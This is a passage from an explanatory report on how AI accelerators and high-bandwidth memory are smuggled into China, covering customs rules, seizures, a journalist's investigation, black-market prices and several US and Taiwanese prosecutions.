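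Passengers who only change planes usually do not enter Singapore or Hong Kong and so do not go through arrivals customs. Both governments can still inspect goods in transit, but they do so to enforce their own laws.

### Arriving in China

International passengers arriving at a Chinese airport choose between a customs channel for people with something to declare and one for people with nothing to declare. Choosing the second amounts to stating that their luggage contains nothing that must be declared, and customs officers can stop anyone who uses it.

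China treats personal articles differently from commercial goods. Residents may normally bring home articles for their own use worth up to 5,000 yuan, about $700, without paying tax. A $25,000 accelerator is far above that limit, and one meant for resale does not qualify for the allowance whatever its value, because it is not a personal article. The importer has to declare it as goods, and the 13% value-added tax on it is $3,250.

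An officer who finds an undeclared accelerator can act on the unpaid tax. Whether the case becomes criminal depends largely on how much tax the traveller evaded. Tax law therefore treats a rare chip much like a box of cheap ones with the same tax due, although an American licensing officer would see them very differently.

A traveller who declares the chip and pays the tax has complied with Chinese tax law, and it is not the Chinese customs officer's job to enforce the missing American licence. Chinese customs has sometimes kept Nvidia's chips out, as when China blocked imports of the H200 in early 2026. In that case it was enforcing China's own policy on which chips its companies should buy, and the US had approved the sales.

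### What officers have caught

Customs officers in mainland China and Hong Kong have intercepted computer hardware many times. Reports of these seizures often appear alongside news about AI chips, but the details of four well-known cases point to offences other than export-control smuggling. The per-item values below are approximate, and the value for the Radeon cards is a rough second-hand price.

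| Place and date | What officers found | Value per item | Suspected offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Pudong airport, March 2024 | 44 used Radeon RX 580 graphics cards | $50 | Evasion of import tax |
| Shenzhen Bay, June 2024 | 596 server processors in a car | $2,600 | Smuggling, with about HK$3 million in tax at stake |
| Hong Kong land border | 70 graphics cards among live lobsters | Not known | Smuggling |
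| Shenzhen Bay, July 2026 | About 225,000 electronic chips in a car | Under $4 | Attempting to export unmanifested cargo |

The Pudong case is the only one of the four that involves an air passenger. Officers noticed an abnormal image as luggage went through an inspection machine, opened the bag and found the cards and several other components. Most were refurbished, and the passenger apparently meant to sell them as new. In *Chinese Customs Intercepts GPU Smuggling Attempt, Capturing 44 “Refurbished” GPUs*, Zuhair attributes such attempts to tax evasion.

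AMD launched the Radeon RX 580 in 2017 as a mid-range card for computer games. It performs about 6 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance of around 200. The US export threshold is 4,800, so anyone could have sold the card to China legally. All 44 cards together were probably worth less than a tenth as much as one H100.

The case shows that Chinese officers can spot graphics cards in a passenger's luggage and will act when they do. It is little evidence of how often this happens, because forty-four cards make a bulky and unusual load, and nobody has published how many passengers got hardware past officers.

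The 596 processors seized by Hong Kong customs supported artificial intelligence and cloud services, a customs investigator said, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong customs seizes 596 high-end CPUs in cross-border smuggling case*. They were CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run a server, not the accelerators that do most of the computation in training a model. Customs valued them at HK$12 million ($1.53 million) and estimated the tax at stake at about HK$3 million, a quarter of their value and nearly twice what value-added tax alone would come to. The investigator did not indicate that the processors needed an American licence. He said customs rarely found such powerful CPUs in smuggling cases, so the seizure was unusual even for the land border.

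American chip rules do not cover lobsters, so a smuggler who carries them in the same load as chips is probably looking for anything that sells at a profit once it has crossed the border untaxed.

In July 2026, Hong Kong Customs seized 225,000 chips from a private car and valued them at HK$6.25 million (about $800,000), or less than $4 each. The same number of H100s would have cost more than $5 billion and would not have fitted in the car's boot. The seized chips were certainly not AI accelerators, though cheap chips can be subject to export controls for other reasons. Officers chose the car based on a risk assessment and arrested the driver and a passenger. Prosecutors charged both men with attempting to export unmanifested cargo.

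Three of the four seizures took place at the land border between Hong Kong and the mainland, where a car can carry far more than an air passenger. Even so, Zuhair put the total for attempts to smuggle computer parts into China at only a little over $4 million across two years, most of it high-end CPUs and GPUs. That would buy about 13 eight-GPU H100 servers at the usual American price, and is a small fraction of the $103 million shipment that one Shenzhen vendor claimed to have arranged in 2024. The tally includes only the cases that one technology site had collected, so it is a poor estimate of all Chinese seizures.

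### No known prosecution of an air passenger

Prosecutors are not publicly known to have charged any airline passenger under export-control law with carrying AI chips in luggage. Such a case may still exist, because courts can keep an indictment sealed until an arrest and a minor case might attract no press coverage.

The prosecutions the US government has publicised concern shipments and the companies behind them. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China* describes an alleged trade in AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars. The charge carries up to 20 years in prison, nearly three times Hong Kong's maximum for unmanifested cargo. In another case, the department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announces conspiracy charges against four people over exports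 of Nvidia GPUs.

When chips travel as cargo, detaining them can give investigators evidence, as a third case shows. After US authorities detained a shipment of GPUs and other equipment, one defendant allegedly directed discussions about a story that would get the goods released, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The detention led people to contact the authorities to account for the cargo, and prosecutors now present those efforts as evidence.

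The lack of passenger cases could mean that couriers are rare, or that they are common but seldom caught. Customs records cannot show which is true, because nobody along the route routinely checks luggage for American export licences. Passengers are subject to the same law as freight companies, and a courier who knowingly carries an unlicensed accelerator to China faces the same 20-year maximum sentence.

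## 2025 and 2026: couriers who carry one or two cards, or memory chips, at a time

Most of the evidence about couriers comes from journalists, because no airline passenger is known to have been prosecuted. The fullest account is *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET*, a film of about three and a half hours released in August 2025 by Gamers Nexus, an American YouTube channel that normally tests computer parts. Steve Burke, the channel's editor in chief, wanted to find one person at every stage between an American selling a graphics card and a user in China.

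### How Gamers Nexus found its sources

Burke and a small crew spent three weeks in Asia. The film's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET*, lists Hong Kong, Shenzhen, Huizhou, Zhengzhou, Taipei and Kaohsiung. He began by emailing Vinci Chow, the Hong Kong economics lecturer who had told Reuters in 2023 about his department's A100s. Burke told the newsletter ChinaTalk that he then typed the names of restricted cards into Alibaba, a Chinese wholesale site, and found them everywhere. He wrote to sellers that he was making a video and would buy a card if they talked to him. Two middlemen agreed, partly because they were curious about how Western media work, and the people he met led him to others.

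This approach finds people who don't mind talking. They were not too hard to find in China, because the sellers were breaking no Chinese law, but anyone with a large business to protect had little reason to reply. The film has about a dozen main sources, and several use nicknames or hide their faces. Most of the sources in Asia told Burke they did not know how the cards crossed the border. He never met the one man who described sending cards out of the United States. The man refused a visit but answered questions by text message, and one of the channel's viewers met him in Arizona.

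Burke reconstructed the chain from people who handled different goods, and no one followed a single card from start to finish. The man in Arizona dealt in RTX 4090s, the Shenzhen middlemen sold Burke an RTX 5090, and Chow's department mostly wanted data-centre accelerators.

### Who handles the cards and what they earn

The man in Arizona is a Chinese citizen who drives around the United States buying used RTX 4090s through sites such as Facebook Marketplace. He pays $2,000 for any model, $400 more than the card's launch price. A private seller who doesn't know his plans commits no offence. The man told Gamers Nexus that he makes just under $300 a card, before fuel, hotels and his own time. A customer in Hong Kong had recently cheated him out of $5,500, which he would have to sell 19 more cards to earn back. He was thinking of carrying cards in his luggage instead but had apparently not yet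 done so, which means he has firsthand knowledge of small-scale smuggling but not of hand-carrying.

The evidence about travellers is weaker. Burke reports that Chinese students abroad regularly fly home with a card bought at an ordinary shop such as Best Buy and resell it. None of his sources is a student, and Chow said only that he had heard of students doing this. Traders have a phrase for this method that compares the carriers to ants moving house.

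Nobody in the film says how much couriers are paid. A student who buys a card and resells it earns the price difference, unlike the student in 2023, who carried other people's chips for $100 each. Chow thought a student could double their money. One Hong Kong shop was asking HK$36,000, about $4,600, for Nvidia's own version of the RTX 5090, which had launched at $1,999. The cheapest RTX 5090s on sale there cost a little over $3,000, which would leave a student about $1,000 at most, and less if a shop bought the card to resell. The student also has to put up the money for the card and loses all of it if customs seizes the card.

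In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in prosthetic baby bumps, and Nvidia publicly mocked such stories as "tall tales". Burke also found a Chinese customs notice about a woman who had arrived from Macau in 2022 wearing a false bump. The story was therefore true, but she was carrying ordinary computer processors and iPhones, not accelerators.

In Shenzhen, Burke wired $3,289 to a trading company and collected a new RTX 5090 from its office. The company had a warehouse in Hong Kong and bought from a distributor there. It sold mainly to other traders in large quantities, so an order for one card was unusual. It also offered an RTX 6000 Pro for $8,600, $100 more than Gamers Nexus had paid for one in the United States. It did not disclose its margin.

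A dealer called Vincent worked on a smaller scale. He took orders online, then walked to the Huaqiangbei electronics market and bought what the customer wanted, so he needed little stock or capital. One of his suppliers would not tell the crew what she charged him, because she thought they were his customers. Vincent did not know which cards Washington restricted and had to ask Burke about the RTX 5090. He sold mostly RTX 4090s, and many of his buyers lived outside China, so some of these cards leave the country again.

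Some cards then go to repair shops. Technicians at one in Zhengzhou took about two hours to double the memory of an RTX 4090 from 24 gigabytes to 48, a version Nvidia does not make. They moved the processor to a new circuit board with room for more memory. The shop put its success rate at 99%. The finished card sells for a little over 20,000 yuan, about $2,800. If the man in Arizona gets roughly $2,300 for an ordinary card, about $500 is left for the Hong Kong reseller, the new parts and the labour.

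Users pay for the extra memory because an AI model has to fit in it. A linguistics researcher at Chow's university said he could wait an extra day or two for a slow card to finish, but a card with too little memory could not run his model at all. Burke, citing the shop, told ChinaTalk that the part that fails is usually a component costing a few cents, while the processor still works. Skilled, cheap repair therefore keeps restricted chips in use longer, so China needs fewer new ones.

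The shop mostly works on cards that customers bring in. It does not set out to serve a black market.

For Chow, who buys at the end of the chain, getting a restricted accelerator is much like any other university purchase. Suppliers take a deposit, promise a warranty and deliver to the campus. They may have a dozen cards in stock. Chow believes the cards almost certainly come in one at a time, and his suppliers recommend plug-in versions because an eight-GPU server is so difficult to smuggle and repair. They advise customers who want a whole server to install it in Southeast Asia and use it over the internet. His department has 50 or 60 GPUs, about 30 of them in the A100's class, which is enough for its research. He thinks the controls do stop Chinese buyers from assembling the thousands of linked GPUs that a leading AI company uses.

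Staff at a testing firm in Taiwan showed Burke larger machines, Grace Blackwell systems, which they said would go on to a customer in China. They did not let him film. Such systems travel as cargo, in crates.

### Why an RTX 5090 cost so little in Shenzhen

A stall in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen, quoted Burke 19,800 yuan, or about $2,750, for a restricted RTX 5090. That was 38% above the card's US launch price. But the card was also scarce in the US, where buyers were paying about $3,050 on average, so the stall's price was 10% below the US average. The card he bought from the trading company cost 8% more than that average.

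These prices cast doubt on the idea that couriers supply the market. Someone who paid $3,050 in an American shop would have lost money at the stall's price even with free transport. Only a buyer who found the card at its launch price could have profited from the trip, with a margin of $750 to $1,290 at the two Shenzhen prices.

China had no shortage of RTX 5090s that summer. The man in Arizona had stopped considering them because oversupply was pushing their Chinese price down so fast that he would have lost money. A Hong Kong shopkeeper said he could order many at once from the mainland, and that they were sometimes cheaper than the RTX 5090D, the version Nvidia designed for China. The oversupply doesn't explain how somebody brought all those cards to market at a cost below the American price.

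Factories in China are the most likely source. Nvidia sells the processor to card makers, many of which assemble the finished RTX 5090 in China. Burke notes that Nvidia does not necessarily track where each card goes. A parts trader in Huaqiangbei and a reviewer with contacts in the industry both told him that local factories supplied the market. A card that never leaves China can sell below the US price because its price doesn't have to cover a courier, air fare or an American shop's margin. The evidence is still hearsay. One factory source said that rejected boards sometimes stay in China for their parts, but nobody showed Burke a diverted batch of RTX 5090s. A card maker that sold them locally would also risk losing Nvidia's business.

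Tax evasion could explain part of the discount. Hong Kong charges no import tax, so a trader can import a card there tax-free and then take it into the mainland undeclared. Evading the mainland's 13% tax saves about $400 on a $3,050 card, more than the $300 by which the stall undercut the American average. Burke did not establish whether the stall's price included tax.

Modification has at most an indirect effect, because the RTX 5090s he saw were unmodified. A rebuilt RTX 4090 cost about the same as an RTX 5090 but had 48 gigabytes of memory instead of 32, so it was the better purchase for buyers who mainly needed memory. This probably reduced demand for the RTX 5090 somewhat.

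Factory leaks and plentiful stock together best explain the low prices. If they are the main explanation, many of the cards on sale in Shenzhen never passed through an airport. The low prices are also not evidence that the export controls worked, because when traders can bring in a card cheaply and with little risk, competition pushes its price towards the price abroad.

### The price rise of autumn 2026

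The bargain did not last. In the table, the dollar figures for yuan prices are approximate.

| When | Where | RTX 5090 price | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Huaqiangbei stall, quote | 19,800 yuan | $2,750 |
| Summer 2025 | Shenzhen trading company, paid | | $3,289 |
| Early September 2026 | South China, quote for a batch of 200 | 42,000 yuan | $6,300 |
| Later in September 2026 | South China, quote for a batch of 200 | 47,100 yuan | $7,060 |
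| 25 October 2026 | Huaqiangbei shops, quotes | 51,000 to 55,000 yuan | $7,650 to $8,250 |
| Peak in October 2026 | Huaqiangbei | above 60,000 yuan | $8,990 |
| November 2026 | Huaqiangbei | about 50,000 yuan | $7,500 |

The September quotes come from *South China 5090 fan cards quoted at 47,100 yuan, up 12%*, by the market-data firm Shanghai Metals Market. The shop prices for 25 October come from 王 (2026), *英伟达“停产传闻”掀起涨价潮，实探深圳华强北*, a reporter's account of visiting the market. One seller there said that 20,000 to 30,000 yuan was last year's price, which matches what Burke found. The peak and the later fall are in Mint's *Chinese traders stay confident of Nvidia GPU supply despite Jensen Huang scandal*.

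Export controls cannot explain most of this rise, because cards that Nvidia may freely sell in China also went up. The RTX 5080 rose from about 8,000 yuan at launch to 17,000, and the much slower RTX 5060 from 2,300 to more than 3,600, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達顯卡傳將停產！陸RTX 5090一日一價 飆至29萬元*. Traders blamed Nvidia for giving priority to data-centre chips. A rumour that Nvidia would stop making the RTX 5090 added to the rush, but the company denied it and prices then eased. In Germany the RTX 5090 launched at €2,329 and cost more than €5,000 by September, Hintze reports in *Preis der Nvidia RTX 5090 geht durch die Decke*.

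A price gap opened between Hong Kong and the mainland. When the South China batch was on offer at about $7,060 a card, the Hong Kong price was $5,600, or $1,460 less. If the mainland quote included value-added tax, as one of the October quotes did, about $810 of the difference was tax. SMM's *Hong Kong, China 5090 price concessions widen to $300, transactions weaken* reported that Hong Kong sellers were closing deals at $5,900 to $6,000 in mid-September, which would cut the difference to about $1,100. Even that was several times what the man in Arizona had made on each card a year earlier, and the trip from Hong Kong to Shenzhen does not require a flight.

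### Memory chips in commuters' bags

On 2 November 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported on couriers who carry a much smaller item, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), across that border. HBM consists of stacked memory chips joined by tiny vertical links. The stack sits beside the AI processor and feeds it data far faster than ordinary memory can. Without it, a fast processor sits idle much of the time. One accelerator typically needs six to eight stacks. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make 97% of the world's supply, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*.

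A young broker in Shenzhen told The Information that a stack of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, sold in China for about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, the memory for one accelerator costs $24,000 to $32,000. *한국산 HBM 빼돌리는 중국 업자 "이건 애국"…수법은?*, a summary by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, adds that he does not consider himself a smuggler. He believes he is serving his country, much as the student from Singapore did.

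US controls on this memory date from December 2024, so they were already in force when a stack cost a few hundred dollars. The changes over the following year were mostly in supply and demand. Memory became scarce worldwide, and Chinese chipmakers relying on the grey market typically paid several times the price outside China, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* reports that China's own producer, CXMT, has only begun making HBM3E and that many of its chips are faulty. Huawei then added to demand by telling some customers to find their own memory for its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027.

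The $4,000 figure comes from one anonymous broker and may be at the high end. Huawei's current top accelerator, the Ascend 950DT, has an indicated price of about $37,000. If it needed six to eight stacks at $4,000 each, memory would make up 65% to 86% of that price, leaving little for the processor, manufacturing and profit. Huawei probably gets most of its memory for less. It says it designed the 950DT's memory itself, but not who manufactures that memory.

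The smugglers rely on a gap in the December 2024 rule, which requires a licence to send advanced HBM to China. The United States presumes that it will refuse one. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the rule covers the Korean companies because they use American manufacturing equipment. But the rule applies only to memory sold by itself. When memory and a processor share one package, officials judge the package by how fast the processor calculates, so a package with top-grade memory and a very weak processor can fall below the limit. Workshops in Shenzhen later recover the memory, ruining some of it.

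This may be illegal, though news reports call it a loophole. The exclusion covers only packages whose "dominant function" is processing, as TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* points out. A package bought for its memory rather than its processor seems to fail that test.

The packages reach Hong Kong as declared exports, probably by air because they are light and valuable. Couriers then take them overland into Shenzhen in luggage, car boots and the bags of daily cross-border commuters. If the smugglers have already got past the American rule by misusing the exclusion, they are most likely hiding the goods here to avoid Chinese tax, which at 13% comes to $520 on a $4,000 stack. They may also want to avoid leaving a record of the buyer. The couriers' pay is not public.

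HBM suits this kind of transport even better than graphics cards do. A stack is about the size of a fingernail and weighs less than a gram. Even if packaging brought the total weight to 100 grams, a single stack would be worth $40,000 per kilogram, roughly twice the figure for an H100 card.

The evidence for the scheme as a whole is weaker than the detail suggests. The Information's sources are anonymous dealers, and TechRadar notes that the report contains no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. No court record or official announcement supports it, according to IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips*. SK hynix says it obeys the export rules and has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

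The method has some earlier support. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis described a similar trade in older memory through Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese chip-design company. Faraday denied breaking any rules, and its president said nobody could recover the memory from such a package. SemiAnalysis believed this trade had stopped by September 2025. It also estimated that China had stockpiled about 13 million stacks, some 7 million of them in the month between when the December 2024 rule was announced and when it was enforced. Those purchases were legal and far larger than anything commuters are likely to have carried.

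Smuggled packages also compete with other grey-market sources. Brokers sell surplus stock from cancelled projects and memory taken from old Nvidia accelerators, according to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026). South Korean customs had found about $560 million of trade violations by May 2026, more than in all of 2025. About a third involved strategic goods such as chips, but the figure does not separate out HBM.

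One smuggler who orders memory from South Korea told The Information that he plans to sell most of his stake in his company in 2027. He said so many imitators now use his route that the authorities are more likely to notice it.

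## 2024 to 2026: smuggling as air freight

A buyer who wants hundreds of accelerators needs a freight company, whereas a commuter can carry memory chips across the Hong Kong border in a bag. Freight also requires paperwork. Someone has to tell the seller who will use the chips, tell customs what is in the crates, and give a delivery address. Each of these answers could be checked, so a smuggler who ships freight has to lie more often than a courier who walks past a customs desk.

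Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have described many of these lies since 2025, and Malaysian customs officers have seized two loads of servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport. A few defendants have pleaded guilty, but most of the other accusations are unproven.

### Sixty baseboards from North Carolina to Hong Kong

Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman near Houston, founded Hao Global in 2014 but did nothing with it until October 2024, when he began using it to buy Nvidia accelerators. He ran the company from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) reports that it agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s for $160.8 million. American prosecutors call the investigation Operation Gatekeeper.

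The Wire China, which gives the fullest account of the court documents, identifies the supplier as Lenovo, a computer maker with head offices in Beijing and North Carolina. Hsu placed his first order in October 2024, for 60 H100 baseboards costing $10.8 million in total. Each board holds eight chips, so the price was $22,500 a chip, close to the usual American price. When Lenovo's compliance staff asked who would use the chips, Hsu named a customer in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen.

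That lie was enough to get Hsu the chips, because a sale inside the United States requires no export licence. He also acknowledged in writing that the goods had to stay in the country unless he obtained a licence.

On 12 November he travelled to North Carolina to inspect the baseboards. A logistics company then took them to New York, flew them to Singapore on 25 November and sent them on to Hong Kong. The papers described them as computer servers, which was close enough to the truth that an officer would have needed some technical knowledge to object. (CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* refers to Hsu's goods leaving on boats, but The Wire China's account of this shipment is more specific.)

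The baseboards weighed about 30 kg each, or 1.8 tonnes in total. Sixty couriers could have carried them, each with one suitcase close to the airline's weight limit, but Hsu needed only one freight booking to ship them all.

Lenovo told The Wire China that Hsu had falsified his identity and paperwork, and there is no sign that the company took part in the scheme. But Lenovo's check on its customer, Hao Global, failed. Hao Global had been dormant for a decade and had almost no assets. According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), the US attorney in Houston said that more than $50 million for the purchases came from companies and individuals with ties to China. Lenovo could not easily have traced that money to its source, since much of it passed through other countries first, but a visit to Hao Global's office would have shown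 that nobody worked there.

### The stop in Atlanta

Hsu's next customer was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. It wired him $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later he paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards. This time he told Lenovo that the user was an AI company in Thailand, where an ordinary buyer did not need an American licence at the time.

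BIS agents stopped the first 32 baseboards in Atlanta on 24 February. CyberScoop reports that the shipping information misclassified the goods. The load was worth about $6 million at the order's average price. This stop is the clearest example in the American cases of officers halting cargo on its way out of the country.

Hsu's supplier kept supplying him after agents caught one of his shipments. On 14 March, 18 days later, he arranged to collect more GPUs from the same distribution centre, according to *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement by BIS special agent O'Neill (2025). BIS may have let Hsu carry on to find his partners, or it may not have warned Lenovo about him.

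### A false brand in New Jersey

These GPUs went to a warehouse in the New York area. Prosecutors allege that workers in such warehouses covered Nvidia's name with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that seems not to exist. The alleged organiser was Fanyue Gong, the owner of a small technology company in Brooklyn. One worker told agents that he had relabelled GPUs for Gong four or five times. Gong had never explained why, but the worker had seen videos about the export ban and suspected that "it was not a good thing".

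Exporters then declared the goods as adapters that needed no licence. O'Neill found that a New York shipping company had filed such records from March to May 2025, listing an air-freight site near Toronto's airport as the final destination. The United States does not require a licence to send such chips to Canada. Click2Houston reports that some goods declared for Canada were bound for Hong Kong.

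In one March shipment, the papers openly listed a Hong Kong logistics company as the recipient of 23 "Sandkyan" items. The false description was enough by itself, because nobody needs a licence to send ordinary adapters to Hong Kong. The export declaration was the weak point because the US government relies on exporters to describe their goods honestly, and officers open only some of the crates.

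The warehouse operation failed because of information from outside the border system. On 10 May 2025 agents learned that pallets of Nvidia GPUs were waiting in a New Jersey warehouse. A representative of the logistics firm that leased the warehouse gave them delivery orders and photographs. A Mandarin-speaking undercover agent went there on 12 May and asked a worker why he was changing the labels, and the worker said it was for "export purposes". The next day agents removed GPUs and other equipment worth more than $30 million.

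Hsu was not the network's only supplier. Some pallets came from a retailer in Massachusetts, and one invoice was for an Australian company's purchase of 100 H200s. Some of the other suppliers may have believed they were making ordinary sales.

### The ransom

The government had the chips, but the people waiting for them thought the undercover agent had stolen them. One offered $1 million for their return, and BIS played along.

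The buyers wanted an inspection before they paid, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company, allegedly helped to organise it. On 27 May the inspectors opened boxes in what was really a government warehouse while agents watched on camera. An associate wired the $1 million to a government-controlled account. Three trucks arrived the following day to collect the goods, and agents intervened.

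Yuan also allegedly directed the discussions about a cover story for the detained goods. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the sworn statement of another BIS agent, one of Yuan's employees cooperated with investigators. The employee said Yuan had rejected the false labels for a different batch of GPUs because they might look suspicious.

### One guilty plea and a delayed trial

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October 2025, according to the Justice Department. Hsu faces up to 10 years in prison for smuggling and has agreed to cooperate. The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026, but there is no public report of a sentence.

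The $160 million figure covers chips that Hsu exported or tried to export. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China and that they stopped about $100 million more from leaving. Hsu had paid his supplier only $53 million, so most of the chips that officials count as stopped had probably never left Lenovo.

Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty, and a change in export policy complicated the case against them. Prosecutors announced the case on 8 December 2025, the same day that President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. About 45% of the chips that Hsu had agreed to buy were H200s. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge ordered the Justice Department to give the defence private White House papers on the policy change, and that he had indicated he might dismiss the case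 if it refused. He then withdrew the demand and postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

The new policy does not make the old shipments legal. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis told CyberScoop that prosecutors still have to enforce the law as it stood at the time. The H200 still needs a licence, and none of the people in this case had one. But the dispute shows how a change in trade policy can complicate an otherwise sound prosecution.

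### A property company with no property deals

In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people with using a Florida front company, Janford Realtor, to send Nvidia chips to China. The company had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

According to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026), the group exported 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand and received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. Accounts differ on whether another 50 chips, all H200s, reached China. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) reports that they did, while Dennis, who cites the Justice Department's releases, writes that agents stopped them.

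One of the four defendants, Brian Raymond of Huntsville, Alabama, was himself a supplier, and Maruccia reports that Janford paid his company $2 million. A supplier that looked up Janford might have questioned why an estate agent needed 400 AI chips. But if the allegation against Raymond is true, the check on the buyer failed for a simpler reason than at Lenovo, because the person who should have made it was part of the scheme.

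In another American case, prosecutors cite messages between the alleged smugglers. According to the Justice Department (2026), Stanley Yi Zheng, of Hong Kong, read a draft sales message in which an American associate named Kelly referred to China. Zheng replied within half an hour, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA," and explained that it would attract the US government's attention. Kelly answered that other people had already heard similar information, and Zheng assured him that "no one can hold it as evidence". Agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and the department charged two US citizens with him.

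### Super Micro and the dummy servers

A supplier can check a customer's paperwork and also inspect the machines after delivery. In the largest American case, prosecutors allege that conspirators prepared for such inspections by displaying dummy servers.

The servers came from Super Micro, a Californian manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, Steven Chang of its Taiwan office, and a contractor, Willy Sun. Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers that were really for China. Workers repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for the onward trip to China, according to The Washington Times (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* describes the intermediary as a Thai company and the final customer as Alibaba, which denies receiving the hardware.

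The Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers from about 2024 onwards, and news reports often give that total as the size of the scheme. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) explains that prosecutors put a value on the diversion to China only for servers sold between late April and mid-May 2025, at more than $510 million. More of the $2.5 billion worth of servers may also have been diverted to China. The $510 million alone is over four times the annual budget of BIS's enforcement unit.

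In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the customer's site. EconoTimes reports that, according to prosecutors, these were non-working dummies, because the real servers had already gone to China. At about 130 kg each, that many real servers would weigh about 270 tonnes.

The Commerce Department carried out its own inspection in December 2025. Prosecutors allege that Sun and others moved serial-number stickers onto the dummies the night before. Prosecutors have a recording of this. Sun then allegedly answered the inspector's questions while posing as a law firm assistant. Switching on a few machines would have been a better check than reading the labels.

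Sun pleaded guilty in autumn 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He must testify if prosecutors ask him to, and the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three men.

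### A staged audit in Taiwan

Prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung allege a similar deception before the sale. On 24 August 2026 they charged eight people, including one employee of Nvidia's Taiwan unit and two of Super Micro's, over the export of servers with B300 chips. They charged a ninth person in a related embezzlement case.

Prosecutors allege that the defendants ordered 130 servers and that 74 of them reached China, according to Techzine's *Nvidia employee suspected of smuggling Supermicro servers* and EconoTimes, which takes both numbers from the indictment. Reports give the number of servers as either 130 or 74, but a report that 130 were smuggled overstates the allegation by about three-quarters.

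Nvidia and Super Micro had stricter safeguards in this case than Lenovo seems to have applied to Hsu. The buyer had to be on an approved list and document who would use the servers and for what. For an order of more than eight servers, staff from both companies also had to inspect the site, according to Focus Taiwan. The buyer on paper was Flying Tiger Technology, and it is not known how the firm got onto the approved list.

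TNW (2026) reports that, for the inspection, the Nvidia employee and a Super Micro colleague allegedly took unsuspecting staff to a data centre where Flying Tiger had never leased enough space. The site also lacked the electricity and network capacity for 130 servers. A B300 server draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so the whole order would have needed nearly 2 megawatts before cooling. The data centre's operator could have told an independent inspector whether Flying Tiger had contracted for that much power. But prosecutors say the people who arranged the visit were in on the plan and reported that the site had passed.

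How the servers travelled is less certain. OECD's *Nvidia and Supermicro Executives Charged in AI Chip Smuggling Scheme to China* (2026) says they went through Japan and Indonesia, but that comes from an AI-generated summary. The main charges are breach of trust and forgery, which let prosecutors focus on how the defendants deceived their employers and falsified documents, although American export controls made the deception profitable.

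### A valid destination on the day of departure

The Los Angeles case of Greg Lui shows a limit to what inspectors at a US airport could have achieved, even by opening every crate. Agents arrested Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, on 1 October 2026. He is accused of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The alleged sales took place in 2023 and 2024.

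Prosecutors say Lui told manufacturers that his customers were in Malaysia and Singapore. Shipments to those countries did not need a licence at the time. One purchase order was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them being shipped from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, but a co-conspirator later emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*.

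An officer in Los Angeles who checked those servers against their papers could have found H100 servers bound for Malaysia, as declared. The false part was what would happen after they landed, and US officers could have discovered it only by investigating the customer or following the goods.

Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia. This is unusual because shipping companies normally transport servers for others rather than buy them. Lui faces charges of conspiracy, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The case has not gone to trial.

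### Two seizures in Kuala Lumpur

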